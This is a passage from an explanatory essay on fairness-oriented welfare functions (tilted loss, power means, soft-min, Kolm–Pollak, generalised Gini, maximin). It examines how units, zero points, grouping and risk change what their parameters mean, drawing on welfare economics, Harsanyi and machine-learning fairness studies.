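| Average loss | 82.2% | 96.6% | 93.4% |
| Tilted loss, t = 0.1 | 84.0% | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Tilted loss, t = 50 | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.4% |

The small tilt sacrifices almost no accuracy. The large one raises accuracy on the rare class by 9.5 percentage points and lowers it on the common class by about 4. Moving the cut-off at which an ordinary classifier chooses between the classes is simpler and did nearly as well here, giving 91.6 and 91.7 per cent.

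The method for choosing t settles much of the ethical question. In the 2023 paper, Li and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 200 and generally picked the one with the best fairness results "while not degrading mean performance". That rule helps the worst-off only when doing so does not lower the average. Applied to Ruth, Sam and Tess, it would always select option A, since B and C have lower averages. The list of candidate values matters too. In the running example, 0.1 would select A, every other value on the same list, from 1 upwards, would select C, and none would select B. Where no single value was best for everyone, as with the credit data, Li and colleagues reported results for several values of t, so readers can see the choice.

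Li and colleagues also combine two tilts, one between groups and one within them. In a harder version of the HIV-1 test, the rare class made up about a twentieth of the data and 30 per cent of the labels were shuffled. With t = 50 between classes and −2 within each class, accuracy on the rare class rose from 24.0 to 77.8 per cent and overall accuracy from 83.1 to 90.0. Such a model gives priority to the class with the worst results but discounts the worst-fitted examples inside it. Its designer therefore has to decide which groups deserve help and which individuals to treat as noise. The 2023 paper warns that a badly chosen t can magnify the influence of biased or corrupted data.

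### Other one-parameter families

Smoothing is only one way to define aggregation functions between the average and the minimum. The other families below also have a single parameter, but it controls something different in each.

| Family | What the parameter sets | Average or sum | Worst-off only | First-ranked option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-min, t | How fast priority grows with each unit of difference | t → 0 | t → ∞ | A below 0.14, B from 0.14 to 0.43, C above 0.43 |
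| Average of the worst share, s | What share of people count at all | s = 1 | s ≤ 1/n | A above 0.58, C below |
| Geometric rank weights, r | How much each person counts relative to the next worse-off | r = 1 | r → 0 | A above 0.50, B from 0.43 to 0.50, C below 0.43 |
| Threshold, Δ | How far above the lowest utility special priority extends | Δ = 0 | Δ → ∞ | A below 4.5, C above |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst cases. Applied to utilities, it is the average over the worst-off share s of the population. With s = 0.1, a policymaker looks at the bottom tenth and ignores everyone else. This is easy to explain, but the cutoff is abrupt, and all gains below it count equally. Moving a unit from a person near the cutoff to the very worst-off makes no difference if both are below it. Li and colleagues describe CVaR as placing a limit on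 the adversary instead of a penalty, since the adversary can freely multiply anyone's weight by up to 1/s but no more.

In the running example, B never comes first under this rule. When s is a half, Ruth gets full weight and Sam gets half as much, so A scores 4.67, B scores 5 and C scores 5.33. When s is two-thirds, A scores 6, while B and C each score 5.5. A committee that only varied s would never learn that B was a serious candidate.

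Generalised Gini functions sort people from worst-off to best-off and give each rank a fixed weight, with larger weights for lower ranks. The welfare function behind the ordinary Gini index is one of these. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) describes a version with one parameter, here called r. The second-worst-off person counts r times as much as the worst-off, the third r times as much as the second, and so on. With r = 0.5, which might look like a neutral default, A and B tie.

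Rosenfeld and Xu recognise that even a plain average involves a value judgement, yet they call r a "design parameter" and present the formula as a simple way to implement a Rawlsian perspective. The Rawlsian description fits only small values of r. With r = 0.9, the formula ranks A well ahead of B and C, as a utilitarian would. The effect of r also depends on the number of people. In a population of a thousand, r = 0.9 puts more than half of the total weight on the seven worst-off. Because the weights depend only on rank, the relative weights of Ruth and Tess are the same whether they are 1 unit apart or 1,000.

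Even well-chosen weights do not guarantee a fair result, because they only determine how outcomes are scored, and the learning algorithm still has to find a better one. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, trained software to gather four crops in a simulated field. With one learning algorithm and ordinary training, the software earned a total reward of 700 but almost nothing from the least-harvested crop. When trained on a generalised Gini function, it earned 483 in total and 52 from the least-harvested crop. With a second algorithm, training on the same function earned nothing from the least-harvested crop.

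Chen and Hooker describe a rule in which maximin applies until its cost becomes too great, when utilitarian aggregation takes over. Hooker and Williams proposed it in 2012:

W = (n − 1)Δ + the sum over everyone of max(uᵢ − Δ, lowest utility)

Everyone within Δ of the lowest utility counts as disadvantaged, and the formula treats each of them as if they had that lowest utility. Chen and Hooker suggest that Δ may be easier to interpret than α, because it is measured in units of utility and defines who is disadvantaged. A hospital could, for example, set it in years of healthy life.

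The priority it produces is less intuitive. A small gain to the worst-off person counts once for every person in the disadvantaged band. Under option C with Δ = 5, all three people are in the band, so a small gain to Ruth counts three times as much as it would in a plain sum. Under option A, Ruth is alone in the band, 8 units behind Sam and 10 behind Tess, so a small gain to her counts no more than the same gain to Tess. Someone who chose Δ to protect isolated people at the bottom would instead give the worst-off person extra weight only when others are close by.

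Chen and Hooker point out another weakness, which is that only the lowest utility among the disadvantaged affects the score. With Δ = 5, the utilities (5, 5, 5), (5, 6, 7) and (5, 10, 10) all score the same, so Sam and Tess could gain or lose several units without changing the score. Chen and Hooker's later version replaces maximin with a rule that raises the lowest utility as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It does this by maximising a sequence of threshold functions, and the same Δ sets the point at which utilitarian aggregation takes over.

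## How units, zero points and grouping change the parameter's meaning

Suppose somebody records the same outcomes for Ruth, Sam and Tess in units one-tenth the size, so that option A becomes (20, 100, 120) instead of (2, 10, 12). At t = 0.1, the soft-min scores of A, B and C go from 7.0, 6.7 and 6.0 to 31.0, 50.5 and 56.9, and the top-ranked option changes from A to C. The power mean's scores all grow tenfold, so its ranking stays the same at every exponent.

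Adding 10 to every original utility has the opposite effect. Option A becomes (12, 20, 22), and at p = −1 the power mean is now 16.8 for A, 16.6 for B and 16.0 for C, so A replaces B in first place. The soft-min scores all rise by exactly 10, which does not change their order.

| Utilities | η at which A gives way to B | η at which B gives way to C | t at which A gives way to B | t at which B gives way to C |
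|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 2.55 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 0.79 | 2.55 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| Increased by 10 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

This pattern arises because a power mean's exchange rate depends on the ratio between two people's levels, while soft-min's depends on the difference. With η = 2, the addition cuts the power mean's rate between Sam and Ruth under option A from 25 to 2.8. With t = 0.1, the finer scale raises soft-min's rate between them from 2.2 to nearly 3,000.

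A value of t therefore has a unit, like a price per kilogram. Sheriff and Maguire (2013), in *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups*, a working paper by two economists at the US Environmental Protection Agency, give the rule for converting t, which they call κ, between units. If κ is 0.5 for an outcome in pounds, it has to be 1.1 for the same outcome in kilograms, because a kilogram is 2.2 pounds. Changing the unit without converting κ may reverse the ranking.

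No such rule corrects a power mean for a shifted zero. Subtracting the constant again restores the old exchange rates, but no new value of η does. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) proves that as the added constant grows, the power mean approaches the plain average at every finite exponent. If everyone in option A gets an extra 1,000, the score at p = −1, less the 1,000, rises from 4.39 to 7.98, close to the average of 8. Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect. If everyone loses 1.9, Ruth is left with 0.1 and Sam with 8.1, so η = 1 now permits taking 81 units from Sam to give Ruth one, where it used to permit taking 5.

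### Normalised and clipped scores

Programmers often rescale numbers to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range, which changes both the unit and the zero point. With a lowest value of 2 and a range of 10, option A becomes (0, 0.8, 1), B becomes (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) and C becomes (0.3, 0.4, 0.5). The top-ranked option changes from A to B under the power mean with p = 0.5, and from C to A under soft-min with t = 1. For any p of 0 or below, A's power mean is now zero. The same rescaling therefore gives Ruth more priority under the power mean and less under soft-min.

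The lowest value and the range also depend on which options are listed. If we add a fourth option, (−8, 0, 0), and rescale again, the power mean with p = 0.5 goes back to ranking A first, even though nobody would choose the new option.

Rescaling each person separately is more drastic. C scores 1 for Ruth, who does best under it, and 0 for Sam and Tess, who do worst under it. Maximin then treats Ruth as the best-off person under C, although Ruth has the least. It picks B, because B leaves nobody too far from their own best outcome. That may be a reasonable aim in a negotiation, but it no longer gives priority to people who have less.

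Clipping, which replaces extreme values with a limit, can cancel the parameter's effect or produce a similar effect without it. Raising every utility below 5 to 5 gives all three options the same minimum. Option A then wins under every power mean and soft-min except the pure minimum, under which all three tie. Capping every utility at 7 instead makes the totals 16 for A and 18 for both B and C, so A loses even under a plain sum.

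Programmers add a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and its size can matter more than most arguments about η. With η = 1, a gain to someone at 0 counts about 1,000 times as much as a gain to someone at 1 if the constant is 0.001, and 11 times as much if it is 0.1.

### Why there are two families

The power mean ignores units and soft-min ignores the zero, and under some fairly standard conditions they are the only functions that do. Cousins's 2021 version for machine learning assumes utilities of zero or more and asks for five things:

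- raising anyone's utility raises the score (with an exception when somebody has zero);
- it does not matter who has which utility;
- the ranking has no sudden jumps;
- people who get the same under two options do not affect which of the two ranks higher;
- multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number does not change the ranking.

Any function that meets all five conditions ranks options the same way as a power mean for some p. If doubling everyone's utility also doubles the score, and a group in which everyone has utility 1 scores 1, then the score itself is a power mean. To get p ≤ 1, Cousins adds the Pigou–Dalton principle, which says that moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes things worse as long as it narrows the gap. *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) weakens this principle, requiring only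 that some transfer from the best-off group to the worst-off, however small, does no harm.

Most of these conditions come from older welfare economics, including work by Kevin Roberts in 1980. If the last condition is about adding a constant instead of multiplying by a constant, the Kolm–Pollak function replaces the power mean, with the plain average as the limiting case. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002), a handbook chapter on such theorems, credits both results to Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson, who published them in 1980 and 1982.

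The argument relies heavily on the fourth condition, separability, which makes the exchange rate between two people depend only on their own two levels. If multiplying everyone's level by the same number cannot change the ranking, the rate between people at 1 and 2 must equal the rate between people at 10 and 20, so only the ratio of their levels can matter. If adding the same number to everyone's level cannot change the ranking, the rate between people at 1 and 2 must equal the rate between people at 11 and 12, so only the gap between their levels can matter.

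If changing the zero or the unit of the utility scale must not affect the exchange rate between people, then a unit of utility has to count the same for everyone. Both requirements have some appeal because a utility scale often has no natural zero or unit, for example when it is estimated from someone's choices between gambles. Suppose the exchange rate between two people whose utilities differ by 1 is R. Going through a person in the middle, the rate across a gap of 2 is R × R. Doubling every utility turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 but must leave the rate unchanged, so R × R = R, and the only positive solution is R = 1.

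The only other possible values of R are infinity and zero. An infinite R gives leximin, which compares the worst-off people first, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on. An R of zero gives leximax, which starts from the best-off.

Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved the full theorem in the late 1970s. As d'Aspremont and Gevers state it, there must be at least three people, a gain to anyone that leaves nobody else worse off must be an improvement, and the ranking must be separable. For any two people, some gain to one must exactly balance some loss to the other. If the ranking is unchanged by both common multiplication and common addition, it is leximin, leximax or a weak form of weighted utilitarianism. "Weak" means that a larger weighted sum always ranks higher, but something else may break ties.

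Treating everyone alike makes the weights equal, and a very mild equity condition rules out leximax. Forbidding sudden jumps rules out leximin too, leaving only the sum. Ordinary maximin is not on the list because it gives no credit for a gain to anyone but the worst-off.

For the separable functions that engineers mostly use, an intermediate value of η requires a scale with a meaningful zero, and an intermediate value of t requires one with a meaningful unit. Income has a meaningful zero, and years of healthy life have both. If a score has neither, someone has to choose a zero before η = 1 has any implications for how to treat people, or a unit before t = 0.1 does.

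Cousins's 2023 paper shows that the choice of p can depend on how the score should treat people at zero. The parameter p has to be above 0 if a gain should still count when somebody else has nothing, and 0 or below if reducing anyone to nothing should reduce the whole score to zero. A reader might well have a firm view about which is right when zero means having no food, but it's hard to see what that choice would mean when zero is a score on a satisfaction survey.

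### Two ways around the theorem

One option is to give up separability. Generalised Gini functions weight people by rank, and multiplying all utilities by 10 or adding 10 to them doesn't change the functions' ranking of options. The switch points for the geometric rank weight r in the running example therefore stay the same whatever the scale.

The trade-off is that the ranking of two plans can depend on someone who gets the same under both. Suppose one plan gives Ruth 2 and Sam 12, another gives them 5 and 7, and Tess's level is the same under either plan. With the ordinary Gini weights of 3, 2 and 1, from worst off to best off, the first plan wins by 50 to 49 if Tess has 20, but the second wins by 17 to 16 if she has 0. It is debatable whether this is a defect, since someone who cares about relative position may think that Tess's level should matter.

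Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion*, objects to the invariance conditions themselves. A person who judges incomes in dollars by some curved formula can divide incomes in yen by the exchange rate, apply the same formula, and get the same ranking, whether or not the formula is a power mean. Sakamoto argues that the usual conditions confuse a change of units with a change in income. At 100 yen to the dollar, going from (1, 5) in dollars to (100, 500) in yen only changes the notation, while going from (1, 5) to (100, 500) in dollars makes people a hundred times richer.

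This seems right. The theorem shows only that we cannot apply t = 0.1 to every scale, not that the value is incoherent. But Sakamoto's conversion requires knowing which scale the value was originally for. It also requires a way to convert between the scales. Yen and dollars have an exchange rate, but there may be no equivalent for two sets of satisfaction scores with arbitrary zeros, and in that case we cannot convert t.

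### Choosing a value before the distances are known

A planner who wants to avoid units altogether can try to state inequality aversion as a pure number. Horton and colleagues do this when they place supermarkets and polling sites with the Kolm–Pollak function. The planner chooses ε, usually between 0.5 and 2 in size, and the program uses κ = αε. The α in this formula is a conversion factor that has nothing to do with α-fairness:

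α = (sum of everyone's distances) / (sum of their squared distances)

If everyone travels about the same distance, α is roughly 1 divided by that distance. Switching from metres to kilometres multiplies α by 1,000, which offsets the change of unit, so ε does not change.

Sheriff and Maguire explain where the factor comes from. Under Atkinson's function, a person whose level is 1 per cent higher gets about ε per cent less weight, whatever their level. Under Kolm–Pollak, the corresponding figure is κ times the person's level, so it varies from person to person. The formula gives the κ that minimises the sum of squared differences between these products and ε.

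The value of α can't be known in advance because it depends on how far people will travel once the new sites are open, which the program is supposed to work out. If α were part of the optimisation, the objective would no longer be the weighted sum that keeps the problem solvable. Horton and colleagues therefore estimate α from the distances to existing sites, hold it fixed, solve the problem and then calculate which ε the solution represents. They aimed for an ε of 2 for polling sites in five American cities.

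| City | Intended aversion | After the first run | After the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salem | 2 | 1.56 | 2.00 |
| Richmond | 2 | 0.90 | 2.00 |
| Atlanta | 2 | 0.74 | 1.98 |
| Cincinnati | 2 | 0.55 | 2.01 |
| Baltimore | 2 | 1.42 | 2.01 |

Every first run fell short of the requested value because better sites shortened the journeys. Shorter journeys mean a larger α, so the κ used in the program was too small. The second run used α from the first solution and came very close. In Cincinnati, saving a metre for someone who lives a kilometre further out counted about 1.4 times as much as saving it for the nearer person in the first run, and 3.4 times as much in the second, although the planner had requested the same value, 2, both times.

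The same thing happened in milder form with supermarkets in 428 cities. The intended aversion was 1, but the realised aversion was lower on average, and it drifted further from 1 as the number of new supermarkets rose from one to five to ten. A second run again corrected this.

Horton and colleagues conclude that solutions are usually not very sensitive to this. Final scores differed by less than 1 per cent between runs in the five polling cities and in more than 90 per cent of the cities with ten new supermarkets. This is less reassuring about who gains than about the total, because different distributions can produce similar scores.

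With only three options, the initial guess can change which one is chosen. Suppose that C is how things stand today and that the planner wants ε = 1. The conversion factor for C is 0.164, and at that value soft-min picks B. The factor for B is 0.127, so a second run picks A. The factor for A is 0.097, and a third run picks A again, which matches the intended ε. A planner who stopped after one run would have chosen B instead of A, with the same intended ε. A city with hundreds of possible sites leaves more room for small adjustments, which is probably why two runs were enough there.

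Recalculating α for each plan also creates a problem. Sheriff and Maguire insist on setting κ once for each kind of outcome, using all the distributions under comparison, because otherwise the function is no longer invariant to added constants. Horton and colleagues fix κ while the program is solving but score each finished plan with its own α. In Richmond, the first plan scored 2,256 metres and the second, which was supposed to be better, scored 2,259. This can happen when plans are scored with different values of α.

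### Pollution, distance and other bads

Analysts have applied Atkinson's income function to pollution and illness, where more is worse, and Sheriff and Maguire show that the usual ways of doing this are flawed. In the earlier example, two people either wait 5 minutes each or wait 1 and 9 minutes. The average is the same, so a function with any inequality aversion should prefer the equal waits.

Entering the waits as negative utilities fails even when the formula gives an answer. With η = 2, the equal waits score −5 and the unequal ones −1.8, so the unequal waits rank higher. The other common methods give the following results with η = 1.

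| Method | Equal waits (5, 5) | Unequal waits (1, 9) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the waits and minimise | 5 | 3 | Unequal |
| Enter 1 divided by the wait and maximise | 0.20 | 0.33 | Unequal |
| Enter 10 minus the wait and maximise | 5 | 3 | Equal |
| Enter 100 minus the wait and maximise | 95 | 94.92 | Equal, barely |
| Sheriff and Maguire's version, minimise | 5 | 6.4 | Equal |

Using reciprocals of waiting times shifts the parameter by two. At η = 2 the two cases tie, because the score is then 1 divided by the average wait. Someone who chose η = 2 to express a strong aversion to inequality would have chosen plain utilitarianism about waiting. Below 2, the function scores unequal waits higher than equal waits with the same average.

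Subtracting each wait from a benchmark at least penalizes inequality, but the choice of benchmark determines how strongly. If it is 10, the unequal waits are as bad as 7 minutes each. If it is 100, they are as bad as 5.08 minutes each. Cousins makes the same complaint about machine learning, where losses such as squared error may have no upper limit, so no benchmark is sure to exceed them all. Flipping, stretching and shifting a loss into a utility always changes the trade-offs, except under the plain average and the worst case.

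Sheriff and Maguire's remedy is to change the sign of the parameter along with the sign of the outcome. Their version raises the size of each harm to the power 1 + ε, rather than 1 − ε, then averages the results and takes the (1 + ε)th root. With ε = 1 this gives the 6.4 in the table, so society would accept a 28 per cent increase in the average wait to make waits equal. The version matches Cousins's malfare with p = 1 + ε. It works only when every outcome is a harm, so a policy that leaves some people with gains and others with losses still needs something like Kolm–Pollak, which accepts both.

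Even with the right formula, the result depends on which harm the analyst measures. Sheriff and Maguire applied theirs to American limits on formaldehyde, a gas that pressed wood gives off inside homes, using ε = 0.25, a common value in studies of income. Before the limits, equality in the concentration of the gas would have justified accepting an average concentration about 2 per cent higher. Equality in the risk of eye irritation would have justified accepting an average risk about 30 per cent higher. Irritation rises faster than concentration, so the people in the worst air are much further from the average in symptoms than in exposure. Concentration matters only because of its effect on health, so the second figure is the better guide.

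### Individuals and groups

Many applications put people into groups and apply the function to the group averages, rather than to individuals as in the examples so far. If Ruth and Tess form one group, their average is 7 under A, 7 under B and 6 under C, while Sam has 10, 7 and 6. Option A now comes first for every finite η and ties with B under maximin. If Ruth is grouped with Sam instead, A wins even under maximin. Ruth's position avoids being averaged with someone else's only if the analyst groups Sam with Tess. The choice of groups can therefore cancel the parameter's intended effect.

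Horton and colleagues describe a neighbourhood of 100 residents, half of whom travel 1 unit to a facility and half 100. If the program averages distances within the neighbourhood first, the equally distributed equivalent is 50.5, the same as if everyone travelled the average distance. If it applies the function to each resident's distance, with an inequality aversion of 1, the result is 62.39. Planners face this choice whenever they let one neighbourhood use several sites. The simplified sum that Horton and colleagues minimise gives the second answer.

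Sheriff and Maguire point out that averaging within groups also makes society appear better off as analysts sort people into fewer groups, until a single group shows perfect equality. Averaging can even make taking from the poorest person look like progress. Suppose one group has utilities of 1 and 19 and another has 2 and 8. Moving a unit from the person with 1 to the person with 8 brings the group averages closer together, from 10 and 5 to 9.5 and 5.5, so a function of the averages shows an improvement.

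Their solution is to represent each group by its equally distributed equivalent. Power means and Kolm–Pollak functions then give the same total however the groups are drawn, as long as each group is weighted by its size. At p = −1, Ruth and Tess together have an equivalent of 3.43 under option A. Two people at 3.43 and Sam at 10 give 4.39, the same score as before. The Gini index does not have this property.

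The average across groups depends on whether they are weighted by size. Suppose 90 people have a utility of 8 and 10 people have a utility of 2. The average is 7.4 if groups are weighted by size and 5 if each group counts once. Splitting the larger group in two raises the second figure to 6, though nobody has gained anything. Cousins requires that splitting a group into parts with equal utility change nothing, which rules out counting each group once regardless of size.

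Cousins's own method still averages losses within each group, so whatever the value of p, a person whom the model serves terribly gets no more weight than a member of the same group whom it serves well. One experiment in the 2021 paper trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year and applied the power mean to the average losses of five racial groups, weighted by population. White people made up 85 per cent of the data. As p rose from 1 to 32, losses generally rose for the White and Asian-Pacific groups and fell for the others. At first most of the improvement went to the Black group, which was nearly 10 per cent of the population. The Native American group, which was under 1 per cent and had even higher losses, improved sharply only at larger values of p.

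Averaging is useful because one person's loss on one prediction is mostly noise, and a function that gives high priority to the largest losses will fit that noise. The same experiment had this problem even with groups. Part of the gain for the smallest groups disappeared on new data, and the problem grew with p, because a few hundred people had so much influence on the result. Finer groups hide less inequality, but each contains fewer people, so its average loss is measured less reliably.

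## What inequality aversion measures in welfare economics

Atkinson applied his function to incomes, and people can have quite different reasons for preferring equal incomes. Suppose that Ruth earns $10,000 a year and Sam earns $40,000. Someone who would rather give an extra dollar to Ruth might be relying on any of three ideas:

- diminishing marginal utility, which means that a dollar does more for Ruth than for Sam;
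- risk aversion, because a person who might turn out to be either of them would want insurance against being Ruth;
- priority for the worse-off, which means that a benefit matters more when it goes to Ruth, even if it would improve both lives by the same amount.

A utilitarian can accept diminishing marginal utility, which is a claim about how money benefits people. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) point out in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* that utilitarians are indifferent to how people share a given total of utility but can still favour equal incomes. If everyone gets the same diminishing benefit from money, an index of income inequality can therefore be based on a plain sum of utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such an index reflects a fact about people's utility functions and no principled aversion to inequality.

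Risk aversion leads to the same formula. Someone who values gambles by the average logarithm of income would treat an equal chance of $10,000 or $40,000 as worth a guaranteed $20,000. This amount is also Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent for Ruth and Sam at ε = 1, even if the gambler has no concern for either of them.

### How the curves combine

Suppose that an income of y gives a person utility

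u = y^(1−γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra income loses its value. Society then ranks distributions by a power mean of these utilities, with inequality aversion η. The power mean depends on u^(1−η), and substituting for u gives

u^(1−η) = y^((1−γ)(1−η))

The result is another power of income, so it matches Atkinson's function with

1 − ε = (1 − γ)(1 − η), or ε = γ + η − γη

With γ = 0.5, Ruth's utility is 100 and Sam's is 200, and an extra dollar adds twice as much utility for Ruth. With η = 0.5, each unit of utility also counts 1.41 times as much when it goes to Ruth, so her dollar counts 2.83 times as much as Sam's. This matches the formula, which gives ε = 0.75 and therefore a ratio of 4^0.75 = 2.83.

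But a utilitarian who believes that γ is 0.75 also arrives at ε = 0.75. So does someone who thinks an extra dollar is worth the same at every income and sets η = 0.75. We therefore can't infer η from how a person ranks income distributions unless we also know what that person believes about γ.

This is why nobody should copy a value estimated for incomes into a function whose inputs already measure utility. The right value for those inputs is

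η = (ε − γ) / (1 − γ)

which is 0.5 if γ is 0.5, and 0 for the utilitarian. Using 0.75 instead counts the diminishing value of money twice. For the utilitarian, it would raise the weight on Ruth's dollar from 2.83 to 3.67. The error can even hide a change of sign. If ε is 0.4 and γ is 0.5, then η is −0.2, which favours people who already have more utility.

When γ = 1, utility is the logarithm of income, and soft-min combines with it more neatly than a power mean does. Because e^(−t ln y) equals y^(−t), a soft-min of log incomes ranks distributions the same way as Atkinson's function with ε = 1 + t. An ε of 1.5 for incomes therefore corresponds to a t of 0.5 for utilities.

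### Harsanyi's case for a plain sum

Harsanyi argued that rational and impartial social preferences give no extra weight to utility gains for people who have less utility. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the mature version of his argument, which uses an impartial observer. The observer compares positions, such as living under option A with Ruth's preferences, and has an equal chance of ending up with any person's preferences. The argument assumes that the observer and the people in the group follow expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities. It also assumes that the observer defers to Ruth when comparing two positions that both come with her preferences. If society ranks options as this observer does, social welfare is the average of everyone's utilities.

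One objection is that the observer needs some attitude to risk, and this attitude is subjective, so different observers would produce different social welfare functions. Mongin and Pivato credit Prasanta Pattanaik with noticing this in 1968. It is also unclear who is judging once the observer has set aside all their own preferences.

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 avoids these difficulties because it has no observer. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lists three conditions. The first two are that each person's ranking of risky prospects follows expected utility theory and that society's ranking does too. The third, ex ante Pareto, applies before anyone knows how the prospects will turn out. If everyone expects to do at least as well under one prospect as under another, society must rank it at least as high, and higher if anyone expects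 to do better. Together, these conditions imply that society ranks prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

A coin toss shows why. Suppose heads gives Ruth 9 and Sam 1, and tails gives Ruth 1 and Sam 9. Each has an expected utility of 5, the same as if both had 5 for certain, so ex ante Pareto makes the toss exactly as good as (5, 5). But society also follows expected utility theory, so the toss must score the average of W(9, 1) and W(1, 9). If W treats Ruth and Sam alike, those two scores are equal. Therefore

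W(9, 1) = W(5, 5)

The geometric mean gives 3 on the left and 5 on the right, so it breaks at least one of the conditions, as does every other inequality-averse function. In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) describes the theorem as an impossibility result for egalitarians, since it rules out any inequality aversion over these utilities.

### What those utilities measure

The utilities in Harsanyi's theorems come from choices between gambles. Suppose well-being can be measured independently of such choices, and Ruth is indifferent between 4 units for certain and an equal chance of 0 or 16. Under expected utility theory, her utility for 4 units is then halfway between her utilities for 0 and 16. Taking the square root of each amount satisfies this, with utilities of 0, 2 and 4 for 0, 4 and 16 units.

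Amartya Sen objected that these numbers predict how Ruth gambles but do not necessarily measure how well off she is. Weymark (2005) summarises the criticism in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, explaining that the theory of gambles supplies only a ranking, while utilitarian conclusions require the sizes of gains and losses to be meaningful.

If everyone gambles as Ruth does, Harsanyi's sum of utilities is a sum of the square roots of well-being, which gives the same ranking as a power mean of well-being with η = 0.5. The theorem therefore allows priority for people with less well-being, but the strength of that priority is set by people's own aversion to risks with their well-being, so η can't be chosen on moral grounds.

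Mongin (1994) quotes Sen's further demand that the weights in the sum not depend on which utility functions go into it, and in particular that they all be 1. The aggregation theorem doesn't meet this demand. Multiplying Ruth's utilities by 10 leaves Ruth's choices between gambles unchanged, so those choices can't show how much one of Ruth's units is worth compared with one of Sam's. Greaves accepts this point.

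Harsanyi replied to the main objection by calling Sen's proposal a "camouflage operation", because Sen would use these utilities to represent people's interests in policy but refuse to call them welfare. Sen thought that people can judge the sizes of gains in well-being by introspection, without considering gambles. Greaves sides with Harsanyi and suggests that, before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not pick out one definite scale. Everyone could agree that Ruth does better under B than under A, and better still under C, even if there were no fact about whether the first improvement was twice as large as the second. On this view, Harsanyi gave "well-being" a precise meaning, and his dispute with Sen is mostly about language.

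Greaves may be right about the word, but the dispute still matters for anyone setting η. Harsanyi's argument supports η = 0 only for numbers that represent how people would choose between gambles. An analyst who measures utility in loan amounts or years of life can't use the argument without evidence that people are risk-neutral on those scales.

### Priority for the worse-off

The philosopher Derek Parfit defended prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, regardless of how much anyone else has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its usual mathematical form is a sum with one term per person, in which each extra unit of well-being adds less than the one before. Power means with η above 0 and soft-mins both rank options as such a sum does. Generalised Gini functions do not, because they weight people by rank. They suit egalitarians,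 who object to the gap between people.

Parfit used the levelling-down objection to bring out this difference. Suppose we cut Sam and Tess down to 2 under option A, so that all three people have 2. An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that something about this change is good, even though it helps nobody, while a prioritarian can deny that. Any power mean with a finite η falls, but this doesn't settle the argument, because an egalitarian can agree that the change is bad overall. Two people can also choose the same η for different reasons, one because of the gap between Ruth and Tess and the other only because Ruth has so little.

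The legal scholar Matthew Adler has developed prioritarianism into a method for evaluating government policy. The method requires a scale of well-being that does not already include priority for the worse off. If Ruth's well-being is the square of the utility inferred from her choices between gambles, η = 0.5 over well-being and η = 0 over utility produce the same ranking of outcomes. If Greaves is right that the word "well-being" doesn't pick out one of these scales, prioritarians and utilitarians may disagree less than they think. Prioritarians also have to explain what to do about ex ante Pareto, as does anyone who uses an inequality-averse rule that ranks risky options by the expected value of its scores.

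### Maximin as a limit

In 1973, Kenneth Arrow described maximin as the limiting case of increasing inequality aversion, and Peter Hammond published a more general treatment in 1975.

As η grows, the power mean's scores approach the minimum, but its rankings approach leximin. Maximin ranks (4, 5, 20) and (4, 6, 7) equally because both have a minimum of 4. A power mean with η = 2 ranks (4, 5, 20) higher, but at η = 6 and every larger value it ranks (4, 6, 7) higher. Leximin also ranks (4, 6, 7) higher, because the worst-off are tied and the second-worst-off has 6 rather than 5.

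For Harsanyi's observer, the same limit would represent unlimited aversion to risk. Rawls rejected this account of the difference principle. Mongin and Pivato explain that he objected to giving the people behind his veil of ignorance equal chances of each position, to having them maximise expected utility, and, more basically, to representing their ignorance by probabilities at all. Risk aversion describes how someone treats gambles with given odds, so people who have no odds may choose cautiously without being infinitely risk-averse. The principle also does not depend only on their caution, because Rawls based his case on reciprocity too.

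Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, show how much depends on having odds. They prove that the sum and maximin share four conditions:

- the rule always selects something;
- it treats everyone alike;
- if some options are best for everybody, it selects one of them;
- an option that wins for utilities arbitrarily close to the actual ones also wins for the actual ones.

The two rules differ in how they combine possible situations. In an example from Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos, two researchers choose between working in a café and a laboratory without knowing the weather. Suppose the café gives them utilities of (9, 1) in sunshine and (1, 9) in rain, while the laboratory gives them (2, 2) either way. If they knew the weather, maximin would select the laboratory in both cases. But if a forecast gives even odds and they apply maximin to expected utilities, it selects the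 café, which offers (5, 5).

The sum avoids this reversal because it selects the café every time. Maximin avoids it only if the researchers have no forecast and each assumes the worst weather for themselves. The café then gives (1, 1), so maximin selects the laboratory again. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos prove that, given the four shared conditions, the sum is the only rule consistent with expected utilities and maximin is the only rule consistent with worst cases. This defence of maximin depends on the case for worst-case reasoning, which looks much weaker when there is a reliable forecast.

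### Before or after the risk

A planner using any inequality-averse function must choose whether to apply it to expected utilities or to each possible outcome. For the coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9), the geometric mean of the expected utilities is 5, while the expected value of the outcomes' geometric means is 3. Economists call these the ex ante and ex post approaches, respectively.

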